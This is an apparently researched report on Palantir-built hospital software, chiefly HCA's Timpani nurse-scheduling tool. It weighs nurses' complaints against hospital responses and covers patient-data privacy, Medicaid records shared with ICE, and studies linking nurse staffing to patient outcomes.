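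NYSNA says all the contracts include safeguards against AI for the first time. They also contain staffing standards that nurses can enforce. NYSNA says the Montefiore and Mount Sinai agreements keep the existing standards and add nurses, and its *Victory* says the NewYork-Presbyterian agreement improves the standards.

The announcements don't give the wording of the AI safeguards. The Lamp, an Australian nurses' magazine, links them to protecting a nurse's clinical judgement. A clause protecting that judgement could help a charge nurse who wants to overrule a patient's acuity score or a suggested assignment. It would probably help less against a low staffing target, since management could argue that a budget isn't a clinical judgement. The enforceable staffing standards are likely to matter more on an understaffed shift, because they apply whether the shortage comes from the target, the forecast,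 an unfilled shift or a nurse sent elsewhere.

For Mount Sinai, a Palantir customer, the safeguards could matter if it began using the company's tools for staffing as well as beds.

Montefiore laid off 12 nurses in July 2026, five months after the contract took effect. TechSpot's *New York hospital replaces 12 nurses with AI* (2026) reports that the union blamed the layoffs directly on AI. If the union is right, the contract's new safeguards did not prevent the hospital from using AI to cut nursing jobs.

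## What data the software holds and who can see it

Palantir's hospital tools need different data depending on what they do. A scheduling tool needs a lot of data about nurses but little about patients. Billing requires mostly patient data, because a hospital that wants an insurer to pay for a scan has to show what was wrong with the patient and what the doctor wrote.

| Function | Main data | Does it need individual patients' records? |
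|---|---|---|
| Scheduling | Nurses' roles, licences, preferences and shifts; forecasts of patient numbers | No, totals are enough |
| Assignment | Nurses' skills; each patient's acuity | Yes |
| Bed placement | Free beds; each patient's location, condition and need for isolation | Yes |
| Discharge prediction | Vital signs, test results, medicines, insurance details, case managers' notes | Yes |
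| Billing and denials | Clinical notes, diagnoses, treatments, claims, insurers' policies | Yes |

Timpani, the main subject of the staffing complaint, therefore probably holds the least patient data. MaineHealth's denials tool, which is unrelated to staffing, probably handles some of the most sensitive records.

### What the privacy law requires

The main US health privacy law, the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act of 1996 (HIPAA), allows a hospital to give a software company identifiable patient records if the company signs a business associate agreement. The agreement limits what the company may do with the records. The company must also protect them, report breaches and, if feasible, return or destroy them when the agreement ends.

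MaineHealth describes such an arrangement, saying that Palantir doesn't "own or control" its data and that MaineHealth decides who has access and for what purpose. There is no evidence that this is false, but Palantir employees could still see patients' records. Palantir says customers sometimes give its employees access to a dataset to help connect and analyse the data. MaineHealth's statement leaves open whether any Palantir employees have such access in Maine. At the nurses' May press conference in Portland, Andrew Gesler raised concerns about patients' personal data, according to a Maine Public story carried by the Bangor Daily News. MaineHealth could answer many of these concerns by publishing the agreement.

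HIPAA lets hospitals disclose patient information to law enforcement in some circumstances, such as when a court orders it. It also doesn't cover the records a hospital keeps as an employer, so it doesn't protect the nurse profiles in Timpani. In those profiles, a standing request for Saturdays off may indicate a nurse's religion, and a sudden run of requests for the same weekday off may mean the nurse is getting medical treatment.

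### Does Timpani use patient data?

Mission Health spokesperson Nancy Lindell said Timpani does not "use patient data", according to Cardinal & Pine. But HCA also says the tool forecasts how many patients a unit will have. Such a forecast requires information about patients.

Both statements can be true if Lindell meant identifiable records. A forecasting model can learn from totals that don't identify any patient, such as 22 patients at 7 a.m. on Monday and 25 on Tuesday. But some program has to calculate those totals from admission records. If HCA's own systems do this and pass on only the results, Timpani never receives a patient's record. If Timpani does it, patient data enters the software, even though the manager sees only a number. HCA hasn't said which system calculates the totals.

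HCA's data scientists have described projects that need more data than a headcount. One builds models of how much work patients with infections will create, and another adapted Timpani to the phases of labour. Even to count the women in each phase, the program needs data on how far along in labour each woman is. If a small maternity unit has only one patient, the count itself describes an identifiable person.

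The "Day-of Assignment Workflow" that Popular Democracy and the American Friends Service Committee list at HCA would need individual records if it matches nurses to patients. It may be a separate product, in which case Lindell's denial wouldn't apply to it.

In February 2026 National Nurses United accused hospital chief executives, including HCA's Samuel Hazan, of "clamoring to hand over patient data to Palantir to automate staffing". The known facts about Timpani do not fully support that accusation, since HCA could automate its schedules without giving Palantir any patient's name.

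### The New York contract

Campaigners obtained one American hospital contract with Palantir, so the public knows its terms in some detail. NYC Health + Hospitals, which runs more than 70 facilities and treats over a million people a year, paid Palantir nearly $4 million from 2023 for its billing software.

The contract let Palantir work with protected health information (PHI), the legal term for identifiable patient records. With the hospital system's permission, Palantir could also remove the identifying details and "utilize de-identified PHI for purposes other than research", according to The Intercept (2026). The quoted passage doesn't list those purposes. It seems to exclude research, the use many patients would probably mind least, but to allow Palantir to test or improve its products with the data.

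There is no public evidence that Palantir asked for this permission or that the hospitals gave it. Adam Shrier, a spokesperson for the hospitals, said they used the software strictly for billing. Palantir's spokesperson, Drew Messing, said the company doesn't use or share hospital data outside the bounds of its contract. But the clause was part of the contract, so Messing's statement doesn't rule out the uses the clause allowed.

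HIPAA recognises two ways to de-identify records. The hospital or company can remove 18 kinds of identifier, including names, phone numbers, Social Security numbers, street addresses and exact dates of treatment. Or an expert can certify that the risk of anyone identifying a patient is very small. HIPAA no longer applies to de-identified data, so only the contract and other laws limit what the company does with it.

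Activists who opposed the contract told The Intercept that research shows re-identifying patients is often trivial. The difficulty depends on what remains in the record. Thousands of people match "a man in his fifties with high blood pressure", but a neighbour might recognise a woman who had triplets and lost a leg in the same year. Doctors' notes are particularly hard to anonymise because a revealing detail can appear anywhere. A program may delete a patient's name but leave in a remark that her brother is the local fire chief.

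Properly de-identified records would be a poor source for immigration agents, though. Agents want to know where someone lives, and de-identification removes the address. They would have to identify the patient and then find the address elsewhere. The clause is a better reason to worry about Palantir profiting from patients' records than about deportation.

It is unclear how many other hospitals have agreed to the same terms. The campaigners' factsheet describes the clause as apparently standard in Palantir's contracts but cites only the New York one. The Intercept reports that such provisions are common in contracts involving health data, so other hospitals probably have similar clauses, with Palantir or other suppliers.

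A large customer can refuse such a clause. England's National Health Service also uses a Palantir data platform, and its contract bars the company from marketing NHS data even in anonymised form. According to NHS England's *Contract explainer*, Palantir can't use the data to develop new products either, for example by training an AI model.

Mitchell Katz, the New York hospitals' chief executive, told the City Council on March 16 that the hospitals would not renew the contract when it ran out in October. He said they had always meant it to be short-term and would do the work themselves. In The Intercept's *Palantir Will No Longer Profit Off of New Yorkers’ Health Data* (2026), Katz describes an "absolute firewall" between patients' data and Palantir's government customers, including ICE. Nobody has produced evidence of a leak through it, but Katz was defending a contract, and an outside audit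 would be stronger evidence than his word.

### How Medicaid records reached ICE and Palantir

The health records the protesters talked about most came from the government. People who apply for Medicaid give their state an address, a phone number, a date of birth and details of their immigration status. The states send records to the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS), part of the federal Department of Health and Human Services. Under an agreement of July 9, 2025, CMS gave ICE direct access to databases covering more than 78 million people, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *State of California v. U.S. Department of Health and Human Services*.

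ICE uses addresses from the health department in ELITE (Enhanced Leads Identification & Targeting for Enforcement), an application Palantir built. 404 Media's *‘ELITE’* reported in January 2026 that the application puts possible deportation targets on a map and opens a dossier on each person. ICE uses the map to find places where many people it might detain could be living.

ELITE also scores how likely each address is to be current. The score depends on the address's source and how recent it is, according to a user guide that 404 Media obtained and the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre quotes. Two examples in the guide score 98.95 and 77.25 out of 100. The sources can include the health department, the federal immigration services agency and a database called CLEAR, probably the Thomson Reuters product of that name. Medicaid records are useful for this because patients have good reason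 to keep their addresses current.

A group of states, eventually 22, sued to stop the sharing. In August 2025 Judge Vince Chhabria temporarily blocked it because the agencies had abandoned a longstanding policy without properly considering the consequences. The agencies then wrote a new policy, and Chhabria allowed part of it on December 29. His *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025) lets CMS give ICE six details about people in the country unlawfully: citizenship status, immigration status, address, phone number, date of birth and Medicaid number. CMS may not share medical records, or anything about citizens and lawful permanent residents. If CMS can't separate the permitted details from the rest, it may not share them.

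Chhabria rejected the states' argument that HIPAA forbids all of this, because HIPAA's rules permit disclosures for law enforcement, including immigration enforcement. The order also protects only data from the states that sued. Florida, Texas, Tennessee and North Carolina, where most of HCA's hospitals are, did not sue, so the order doesn't cover their Medicaid patients.

The government broke the limits nine days after the order. On January 7, CMS sent ICE a file with data on millions of people, including many who were in the country legally. A separate file on refugees in Minnesota included US citizens. The states went back to court in March, and on April 30 the government agreed to pause its use of their Medicaid data for immigration enforcement (Adlin, 2026, *Gov't Pauses Medicaid Data Use For ICE Amid Injunction Fight*). Chhabria suspended the sharing in late May. In July the government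 admitted that CMS had sent ICE the January file again by mistake. ICE deleted it, searched more widely the next day, and found that about six users still had copies of the original.

Court filings that month also showed that ICE had passed the improperly shared data to Palantir. The states asked how the government knew that its contractors had deleted it. According to NHPR's *ICE shared Medicaid data it wasn't supposed to have with Palantir* (2026), officials answered that they had shared the data in a Microsoft Teams chat and had since deleted it there. Somebody could have downloaded the file before it was deleted. Palantir separately told NPR that it had purged the dataset on the government's instructions.

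National Nurses United says ELITE finds people to arrest "using improperly obtained Medicaid data". Most of this claim is well supported. ELITE uses addresses from the health department, which runs Medicaid, and Palantir received Medicaid data that ICE should not have had. But the filings reported in July don't show that that data went into ELITE. The December order made some sharing lawful, so ELITE could have been using Medicaid addresses that ICE was entitled to.

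On September 3, Judge Chhabria ruled that ICE can't have the Medicaid data of immigrants with valid visas, according to Becker's *California judge limits ICE access to Medicaid data*. The judge told the two sides to work out an agreement on others who are in the country lawfully but temporarily, and was unsure how the order should apply to people who came as children and have permission to stay under the DACA programme.

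### Is there a link to hospital software?

The records went from state Medicaid agencies to CMS, then to ICE, and from ICE to Palantir, without passing through any hospital's Palantir software. The files include patients at hospitals that have never dealt with Palantir, as well as patients at Tampa General, and those patients would stay in them even if every hospital cancelled its Palantir contract.

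Hospitals add to Medicaid's records whenever they bill the programme, and the New York software was partly meant to improve those bills. But a hospital has to bill Medicaid to get paid, whichever company's software it uses.

There is also no public evidence that ICE has obtained records from a hospital's Palantir system by any other route. The campaigners' factsheet discusses the New York clause and ELITE under one heading, "Healthcare data is being used for immigration enforcement", which makes them look connected, but it gives no example of a hospital's records reaching ICE through Palantir. It notes that the health department and the Department of Homeland Security both use Foundry, the platform behind the hospital tools, but using the same software doesn't by itself give one customer access to another's data.

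Palantir says its customers are in charge of keeping the data apart. "Our customers control their own data and manage access to that data," it told NPR, adding that it doesn't store the data or use it for its own purposes. In a letter of March 6, 2026, posted by the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, Palantir (2026) wrote that it had long believed its software needed the strongest privacy controls, whether or not the law required them. As an example, it said it had built for the main principles of the EU's data protection law well before that law was final.

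The Teams chat shows the limits of such controls. Foundry may record and restrict who opens a file inside it, but this doesn't protect the file once someone sends it through a chat program. Customer control also protects people only if the customer is careful. ICE, the customer here, had data that a court had forbidden it to have. Palantir says it deleted the data when the government told it to.

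Palantir's customer for a hospital's records is the hospital itself, which has much better reasons to keep ICE from seeing them. Immigration authorities could still go to court for particular records, but they could do that at any hospital, whether or not it uses Palantir's software.

Patients may still be afraid. In the states' lawsuit, Medicaid officials and healthcare providers described immigrants leaving the programme and avoiding emergency and preventive care because of the data sharing. A patient who knows that both ICE and the local hospital use Palantir can't easily check that the two systems are separate.

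## What nurses say went wrong, and what hospitals and Palantir answered

Nearly all of the nurses' staffing complaints concern one product, Timpani, so it matters whether the person complaining works at a hospital that has it. HCA says more than 130 hospitals now do, according to El Financiero's *IA ‘esclaviza’ a enfermeras en Estados Unidos* (2026), a Bloomberg story in Spanish.

| Claim about Timpani | Who made it | Does the speaker's hospital use Timpani? |
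|---|---|---|
| It assigns patients, and nurses are sometimes short-staffed | Monica Gonzalez, Austin, August 2026 | Unclear |
| It often recommends a "skeleton crew" and ignores specialised training | Rebecca Speas, Asheville, August 2026 | No, according to both the hospital and Speas |
| It moves staffing decisions from local managers to Nashville | National Nurses United, April and August 2026 | The union names no hospital |
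| It produces faulty schedules | National Nurses United, February 2026; nurses interviewed for Wells and Park's report, November 2026 | Apparently yes, for some of the nurses interviewed |

### Patient assignments and short shifts

Gonzalez made the broadest claim, saying in Austin that "Timpani is used for making patient assignments, staffing," and that "sometimes they short-staff them," according to KWBU. KWBU doesn't name Gonzalez's employer. HCA runs the St. David's hospitals in the area, and about two-thirds of HCA's hospitals have Timpani, so a St. David's nurse could well be using it. That is only a guess, however, and none of the four hospitals that HCA's magazine names in connection with Timpani is in Austin.

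The part about patient assignments may describe HCA's "Day-of Assignment Workflow" rather than Timpani. Nancy Lindell, the spokesperson for Mission Health in Asheville, said Timpani helps "optimize patient care teams," according to Cardinal & Pine. That probably means choosing a good mix of nurses for the shift, which HCA has stressed elsewhere, though it could mean dividing patients among nurses.

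HCA's nurses are plausibly short-staffed at times, but the cause is harder to establish. Gonzalez began by talking about Timpani but then said "they" short-staff the nurses, which may refer to the managers who use it. If so, the complaint is partly about management, though Gonzalez also said that people, not "an artificial intelligence machine," should make these decisions.

HCA's nurses also complain of short staffing without mentioning software. In written testimony to the Senate, an HCA nurse named Drummond described watching patients die because of the company's "intentional decisions to short staff our hospital." The testimony cites a penalty against Mission, so that was probably the hospital, and Mission says it doesn't use Timpani. Nurses at HCA's Fort Walton-Destin hospital in Florida planned a picket for June 2, 2026. National Nurses United's *HCA Fort Walton-Destin Hospital nurses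 to hold informational picket for patient safety* gives their main concerns as short staffing and management's failure to deal with workplace violence. Timpani could still make an existing problem worse, but an understaffed shift at an HCA hospital isn't by itself evidence against the software.

### The "skeleton crew" and specialised training

Speas, a cardiac nurse at Mission Hospital, said that Timpani often recommends "a skeleton crew" for a shift and fails to account for nurses' specialised training. Mission doesn't have Timpani, so Speas must have been describing other HCA hospitals. Colleagues there may have told Speas about it through the union, which would be a reasonable source, but Cardinal & Pine doesn't say where the information came from. Nobody has published the figures needed to check how often Timpani recommends too few nurses.

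Lindell replied that the union "inaccurately describes" Timpani, but didn't address the skeleton crews or the training in the quoted reply. Lindell speaks for a hospital system that doesn't use Timpani, and the nurse also works where it isn't running. Theirs is the most detailed public exchange about the tool.

HCA Healthcare's documents contradict Speas on training, at least in general terms, because they list nurses' "competencies" among the schedule generator's inputs. But a program that uses this information can still miss the skill needed on a particular night if the nurses' profiles aren't detailed enough.

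Suppose a cardiac unit needs six nurses on every shift, day and night. That makes 6 × 14 = 84 shifts to fill a week, which 28 nurses can just cover by working three each. Only four of them can run a balloon pump, a machine that helps a failing heart move blood. If the profiles say "cardiac nurse" and nothing about the pump, the program will treat all 28 as interchangeable. Choosing six of them at random would leave a shift with nobody trained on the pump with a probability of

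(24 × 23 × 22 × 21 × 20 × 19) ÷ (28 × 27 × 26 × 25 × 24 × 23) ≈ 0.36.

That is about five of the 14 shifts each week. All of them would look fully staffed by qualified cardiac nurses, and a nurse working one of them could fairly say the software had ignored specialised training.

Adding the pump to the profiles would help but wouldn't solve the problem. Four trained nurses working three shifts each can cover at most 12 of the week's 14 shifts. To cover the other two, the hospital has to train a fifth nurse or pay for extra shifts. A human scheduler would have the same problem, though an experienced one would probably notice it sooner.

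Speas said that Timpani "recommends" a "skeleton crew." This could come from a low staffing target, a low forecast or a suggestion to move nurses elsewhere. If "recommends" is accurate, someone at the hospital still has to accept the recommendation.

### The office in Nashville

In April 2026 National Nurses United wrote that Timpani moves staffing decisions from local managers to "a centralized office in Nashville." By August, the union was calling it "an anonymous office." Neither announcement identifies the office or any decision it has made.

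The claim, taken literally, is wrong for at least some hospitals. Michael Schlosser, HCA's transformation chief, has complained that managers rewrote Timpani's draft schedules, which they could not have done if HCA had removed them from scheduling. At TriStar Hendersonville in Tennessee, Kalli Lynch still creates the schedules for newborn intensive care, and Chesaney Leach promised to review those for the medical and surgical units.

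A weaker version of the claim is quite plausible, because HCA's head office may set the staffing targets and the weights in Timpani's schedule generator. HCA could settle this by saying who controls them. The union says HCA's hospitals have refused to give its nurses more information about the work with Palantir.

HCA can also control staffing from above without scheduling software. Andrea Leone, for example, supervised a pharmacy team at Mission Hospital that checked which medicines arriving patients were taking. According to *Pharmacist Sues HCA, Mission, and Manager for Firing Her Over LinkedIn Comment*, she alleges in a lawsuit that Mission blocked the hires needed to keep the team fully staffed, then fired her for criticising its staffing online. Her claims concern pharmacy staff, not nurses. But if her claims are true, she ran a team without being able to decide its size, much like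 a nurse manager who can write any schedule but can't hire anyone.

### Six shifts in a row

The union complained briefly about faulty schedules in February, when it announced a vigil in Palo Alto. More detail came in November from nurses interviewed for Wells and Park's AI Now Institute report. They said Timpani had scheduled six shifts in a row, ignored requests for time off and left one intensive care shift badly short of nurses, according to 格隆汇's *研究：部分工会护士反映医院AI工具可能在“帮倒忙”* (2026), a Chinese news summary of the report.

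These are the most specific complaints about Timpani from nurses who appear to have used it. Amber Retzloff, a critical care nurse in Florida who criticised it to Wired, seems to be the only named critic whose hospital is known to have it. Valerie Jean, whom the union quoted in April, works in the float pool at HCA Florida Fawcett Hospital, covering whichever units need help. Jean would be well placed to notice understaffed shifts, but the published remarks are about what HCA might do with AI, not any particular schedule.

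Six shifts in a row is an exhausting schedule. At 12 hours each, it would mean 72 hours of work in six days. A program could produce it without breaking an ordinary limit on weekly hours, as in this invented example:

| | Sun | Mon | Tue | Wed | Thu | Fri | Sat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Week 1 | Off | Off | Off | Off | Works | Works | Works |
| Week 2 | Works | Works | Works | Off | Off | Off | Off |

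The nurse works 36 hours in each calendar week, a normal full-time load with no overtime. A rule that checks one week at a time will find nothing wrong. To prevent the run, the program needs a rule that looks across the weekend. If w(n, d) is 1 when nurse n works on day d and 0 when the nurse is off, then

w(n, d) + w(n, d + 1) + w(n, d + 2) + w(n, d + 3) ≤ 3

for every day d, which allows at most three working days in a row. It is unclear whether Timpani has a limit like this.

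Not every run of six shifts is a mistake, either. If this nurse next works on the Thursday of week 3, the nurse gets eight days off, which some nurses ask for. The schedule is faulty if the nurse didn't ask for it. It also matters whether the nurse worked the shifts or only saw them in a draft. El Financiero reports that the program had forced nurses to work six consecutive shifts, while the summary by 格隆汇 says only that it had scheduled the shifts. If nurses worked them, either a manager approved the schedule or nobody checked it properly.

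Nurses can have real grievances about time off even if HCA is right that Timpani grants 98% of requests not to work on a given day. In a unit of 30 nurses who each make four requests per schedule, the program would refuse two or three of the 120 requests. At the same rate, 1,000 such units would have about 2,400 refusals every scheduling period. A nurse who has to work a day she asked to have off also can't tell whether the program considered her request and refused it or never received it.

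The understaffed intensive care shift is the most serious of the three complaints because the patients are so ill. It is also the hardest to trace to the software. If the posted schedule had too few nurses, the manager had days or weeks to find more. If the gap appeared later because someone called in sick, the schedule wasn't the cause.

### How far the interviews go

Wells and Park held eight focus groups with a total of 16 registered nurses in six states, and a workshop with about 60 nurses. All the nurses belonged to National Nurses United. The focus groups averaged two nurses each, so they were closer to joint interviews. The report also covers a patient monitoring device and a program for writing up patient records, so some of the 16 nurses may not have worked with Timpani.

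HCA replied that nobody can judge the software by the opinions of 16 union members, and that it had saved nursing managers a great deal of time. HCA is right that 16 people can't show how common these experiences are. Wells and Park acknowledge this, and say their sample is also too small to compare different kinds of hospital. But a few nurses can show that a problem exists. If one nurse has a posted schedule with six consecutive shifts that she didn't request, HCA should explain why its rules allowed it, however satisfied everyone else is. Saving managers time also doesn't resolve a complaint about too few nurses.

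Documents written at the time would be stronger evidence than interviews. Nurses in the union who think their workload is unsafe can file an "assignment despite objection" form to record the problem and notify their manager. No such forms from a Timpani hospital appear to be public, and neither does any labour board ruling about the tool. The closest thing is the grievance over scheduling preferences at HCA's psychiatric centre in Missouri. It supports the complaint about ignored requests more than the one about understaffed shifts, since a unit can refuse everyone's preferred days and still have enough nurses.

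### Whether HCA wants fewer nurses

The union's accusations have become stronger. Gonzalez said in August that nurses were "sometimes" short-staffed. In December, nurses planning a protest in Tampa claimed that HCA was working with Palantir to cut staffing, according to WGCU's headline. Two days after the date set for that protest, Targeted News Service distributed excerpts from a 13-page union report called *Programmed to Understaff*. Medicare4All's petition accuses HCA of automating unsafe staffing "to boost profits."

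Like any for-profit hospital company, HCA has a financial reason to employ fewer nurses, but it could also save on overtime and agency shifts without cutting staff. To show that HCA wants cuts, the union would need more direct evidence, such as an instruction to lower staffing targets when a hospital adopts the tool. The interviews describe bad schedules, which could just as easily come from poor rules or careless checking.

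### Why a manager might accept a bad schedule

Lindell responded mainly that Timpani "does not independently make scheduling decisions" and that nurses and nurse leaders use it as a resource. Lindell also said that HCA's nurses helped create it, though most of the contributors HCA has named are managers.

The important word in Lindell's answer is "independently". A manager can have the final say and still find the program's recommendation hard to refuse.

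Money is the most obvious reason. Swapping two nurses' Saturdays costs the hospital nothing, but adding a nurse to every shift is expensive. Suppose the program recommends five nurses for every shift, and the manager thinks the unit needs six. Over a 28-day schedule with two 12-hour shifts a day, the extra nurse adds 56 shifts, or 672 hours. If an hour costs the hospital $60 in pay and benefits, the total is $40,320. The manager may be free to ask for the sixth nurse, but then has to justify the cost to someone who can point out that the software recommended five.

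This difference may explain much of the disagreement. The edits Schlosser complained of seem to have reflected managers' relationships with their teams. Such edits change who works, but not necessarily how many people work. So HCA could be right that managers control the schedule, and nurses could also be right that nobody on the unit controls the number of staff, which matters most to them.

Managers are also short of time. A unit with 30 nurses who each work three shifts a week has 360 shifts in a four-week schedule. HCA says scheduling now takes about three hours. Even if the manager spent all of that time checking the draft, they would have about 30 seconds per shift. That is enough to notice an empty night, but perhaps not a run of six shifts that crosses from one week to the next.

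Habit may also matter. Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room* describes a case involving a different kind of software at a hospital in Henderson, Nevada. Adam Hart, a nurse, was hearing about an elderly woman who had just arrived by ambulance with dangerously low blood pressure when the hospital's system flagged possible sepsis. The charge nurse turned the alert into an order, telling Hart to take the patient to a room immediately. A manager could similarly turn a recommended number of nurses into an order, although managers have days to think about a schedule and the charge nurse had only moments.

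It can be hard to say who is responsible for a bad result. Wells and Park write that hospitals often expect nurses to work with AI tools without guidance on who is responsible for the tools' errors. HCA's position implies that the manager is responsible, because the manager approved the schedule. That is fair only if the manager had time to find the error and authority to fix it.

### Staff who like Timpani

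The favourable accounts from named staff all come from HCA's magazine. Leach said that Timpani left more time to talk with staff and patients, and that its developers were always around to deal with glitches. Lenora King, the licensed practical nurse in Orlando, took a couple of weeks to get used to it but then found it better than the old system. Lynch likes being able to change a schedule from anywhere.

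Nothing suggests that these three are insincere, but HCA chose them for an article promoting the tool, just as the interviewed critics all came from a union campaigning against it. HCA's objection to judging Timpani by 16 people also applies to this article, which quotes three.

More importantly, none of the three says that units have more nurses, or enough nurses. Lynch mentions that the app "lets you know if extra help is needed" so that nurses can pick up another shift. This helps nurses who want the extra pay, but it also means that some shifts still need people after the schedule is out. A nurse could like the app for Lynch's reasons and still agree with the union about staffing.

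HCA also reported more than 26,000 downloads of the mobile version by mid-March 2025. This shows that the app had spread widely, but not that nurses liked it, because nurses would install it whatever they thought of the schedule if it were the easiest way to check their next shift.

### Palantir's silence on staffing

Palantir doesn't appear to have answered the staffing complaints in public. It has responded to questions about patient data, both in statements to reporters and in its letter to the Electronic Frontier Foundation, but those responses don't deal with how many nurses a unit has. The Asheville report quotes HCA's side and not Palantir's. (The newspaper's owner, USA Today Co., is itself a Palantir customer, as an editor's note discloses.)

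Palantir may be leaving the matter to HCA, which owns Timpani. That would fit Palantir's usual position that customers control how they use its software. It would be a reasonable answer to complaints about staffing targets, if HCA sets them, but a weaker one to complaints about the forecasts or the schedule generator, because Palantir's engineers may have written parts of those.

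## What independent evidence shows about staffing software, staffing levels and patient harm

Nobody outside HCA and Palantir appears to have published an evaluation of Timpani. There doesn't seem to be one in PubMed, the main index of medical research, or in the trade press. So there are no independent figures on whether units have had more or fewer nurses since adopting the tool, or on what has happened to overtime, turnover or patients. HCA's own results cover the time managers save and the days off nurses get. According to Becker's Hospital Review, HCA's leaders hoped in 2023 that the tool would help the company keep its nurses. HCA could easily check whether it has by looking at its own turnover records.

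HCA doesn't have to prove that the tool works. Castillo (2023), in *Written Statement for AI Insight Forum*, complained to the Senate on behalf of National Nurses United that hospitals can introduce AI with no requirement for external validation. This is broadly right for scheduling software, because federal law exempts hospital administrative support software from medical device rules. Castillo's best example of the danger is a sepsis alert that hundreds of hospitals adopted. It missed more than 67% of cases when outside researchers tested it.

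Because there is no direct evidence, the union's argument has to be judged in two steps. Good research shows that too few nurses can harm patients, but there is only indirect evidence that Timpani leads to fewer nurses on a unit.

### Staffing levels and deaths

*Nursing Team Composition and Mortality Following Acute Hospital Admission* (Griffiths, Saville and colleagues, 2024) is the largest recent study. It linked the rosters of 185 wards to 626,313 admissions between 2015 and 2020 at four English hospital trusts, which are health service bodies that each run one or more hospitals. It counted a day as understaffed if the ward had fewer registered nurse hours per patient than its own average. For each understaffed day in the first five days of a stay, a patient's hazard of death (roughly, the risk of dying at any given moment) was about 8% higher, after allowing for age, diagnosis and other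 illnesses.

The model multiplies these increases, so a patient with three understaffed days has a hazard about 26% higher (1.079³ ≈ 1.26) than a similar patient with none.

The researchers compared each ward with its own average, so they did not assume that an intensive care unit and an ordinary ward need the same staffing. But under this method, a ward that is two nurses short every day counts as understaffed only on days when staffing falls below its usual level. The method would therefore miss much of the harm from a permanently low staffing target, which is what the union most fears.

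The size of the effect is uncertain. *Costs and consequences of using average demand to plan baseline nurse staffing* (Saville, Monks and colleagues, 2020) reports that earlier research in England and the United States put the increase at only 2% to 3% per day of low staffing.

A Japanese study of 77,289 admissions to 82 wards, *Hospital Nurse Understaffing and Patient Mortality, Readmission, and Length of Stay* (Morioka, Moriwaki and colleagues, 2026), found a smaller difference between patients. Before any adjustment, 3.3% of patients who had less than their ward's usual staffing died in hospital, compared with 2.5% of the others. After the researchers matched patients of similar age and illness, the figures were 3.1% and 2.8%. More than half of the original difference had come from the patients with less staffing being sicker to begin with. The remaining gap is roughly one extra death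 per 300 patients, and it appeared for day shifts but not for evenings and nights.

*Association Between Nurse Staffing Coverage and Patient Outcomes* reports a far bigger effect from eight public hospitals in Catalonia. Patients who received more than 90% of the nursing hours they needed were 59% less likely to die than those who received less. Nurse staffing alone probably doesn't explain such a large difference. The study compared different patients during a single period, so well-staffed wards may also have had better equipment or patients who were easier to treat.

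None of these researchers assigned staffing levels at random, and an unexpected rush of very ill patients could both stretch the nurses and increase deaths. Still, the studies all link lower staffing to worse outcomes, and an obvious explanation is that a nurse with too many patients may not notice in time that one is getting worse. *Nurse understaffing associated with adverse outcomes for surgical admissions* also found a wide range of worse outcomes in England, and most of the effects were larger for shortages of registered nurses than of assistants.

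HCA's nurses may well be right when they say a unit is short-staffed, so their reports also deserve some weight. *Performance of the Safer Nursing Care Tool to measure nurse staffing requirements* compared nurses' reports of staffing with the shortfalls calculated by a scoring system that many English hospitals use. For each missing hour of registered nursing per patient day, the odds that nurses reported enough staff for good care fell by 11%, and the odds that they reported leaving care undone rose by 14%.

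In the English data, filling gaps in registered nursing with permanent staff would cut the risk of death by an estimated 7.7%, compared with 4.1% for temporary nurses. Timpani's app offers open shifts to HCA's own staff. This counts in the tool's favour when a nurse who knows the ward takes the shift, because patients probably do better with that nurse than with an agency nurse who doesn't know it.

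Hiring enough permanent nurses can also be good value. Saville, Jones and colleagues (2025) used the same English data in *Cost-effectiveness of eliminating hospital understaffing by nursing staff* to estimate that ending understaffing would cost £2,778 for each additional year of life in good health. It would save money overall if shorter hospital stays were counted as savings. American wages and prices differ, so these figures don't apply directly to HCA, but they are a reason to doubt that the cheapest roster minimizes a hospital's total costs.

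### Studies of scheduling software

There is much less research on what scheduling software does in real hospitals. *Explainable AI for Equitable Nurse Scheduling* describes one of the few tests, at a 671-bed hospital in Taiwan. In the first half of 2023, managers in eight departments scheduled 156 nurses by hand. In the second half, they used a program that predicted each nurse's capacity for work and then searched for the best schedule.

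The time spent on scheduling fell from 32 hours a month to six, and the error rate fell from 18.3% to 4.8%. Nurses' satisfaction rose from 3.2 to 4.4 out of 5. However, the study had no comparison group, and the researchers didn't measure patients' outcomes.

Some of the fairness figures also look odd. Before the program, the least experienced nurses had 69 night shifts, 69 weekend shifts, 69 overtime shifts and 69 runs of consecutive nights. Afterwards they had 49 of each. Four separate counts are very unlikely to match both before and after, so the claim that the program removed all bias against new nurses needs checking.

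Unlike HCA, the Taiwanese researchers published their rules. Their program must put the required number of nurses on every shift and cannot schedule anyone for more than five days in any six, so it could not have produced the six consecutive shifts that nurses complained of at HCA. The researchers also published the weights it gives each goal, which four nurse managers and two data specialists had agreed on. An even workload counted for 30%, nurses' preferences for 25%, and avoiding understaffing and overstaffing for only 10%.

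Between 2021 and 2023, LA General, a public hospital in Los Angeles, introduced ASTER, a system that combines scheduling, shift swaps and scores for how much care patients need. According to the hospital's *A Better Schedule, A Stronger Team*, the share of staff who found scheduling fair rose from 38% to 50%, and more inpatient nurses agreed that there were enough staff for good care. Turnover fell from nearly 22% in 2022 to just above 10%.

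The hospital's own nursing managers ran this study, again without a comparison group. Turnover was falling at many American hospitals as the pandemic eased, so the improvement can't all be attributed to the software. California's fixed ratios also prevented the hospital from using ASTER to assign nurses more patients than the law allows. Even so, the results are evidence that scheduling software doesn't always make staffing worse. They suggest that nurses can like such a system when it accounts for patients' needs and nurses help design it.

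Varghese also cites Duke Health in North Carolina, which reported that it predicted its staffing needs with 95% accuracy, that it saved $40 million a year in labour costs, and that burnout among nurses had fallen. The savings could have come from using fewer agency nurses or from putting fewer nurses on each shift.

### What happens when a hospital schedules for an average day

Computer simulations can test staffing plans that would be dangerous to try on real patients. In a 2020 paper, Saville and colleagues simulated staffing using a year of records from 81 wards in four English hospitals. For each shift, the program drew a number of patients and their care needs from the ward's records, then removed a few nurses to account for sickness. A short-staffed ward could borrow spare staff from a similar ward. If that failed, it requested temporary staff, who were available between 5% and 45%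 of the time.

The researchers compared three staffing plans. The first, which is the usual method, scheduled enough staff for average demand. The second scheduled 80% of that number and relied on flexible cover. The third scheduled about 10% more staff than the first, with the aim of meeting demand on nine days out of ten.

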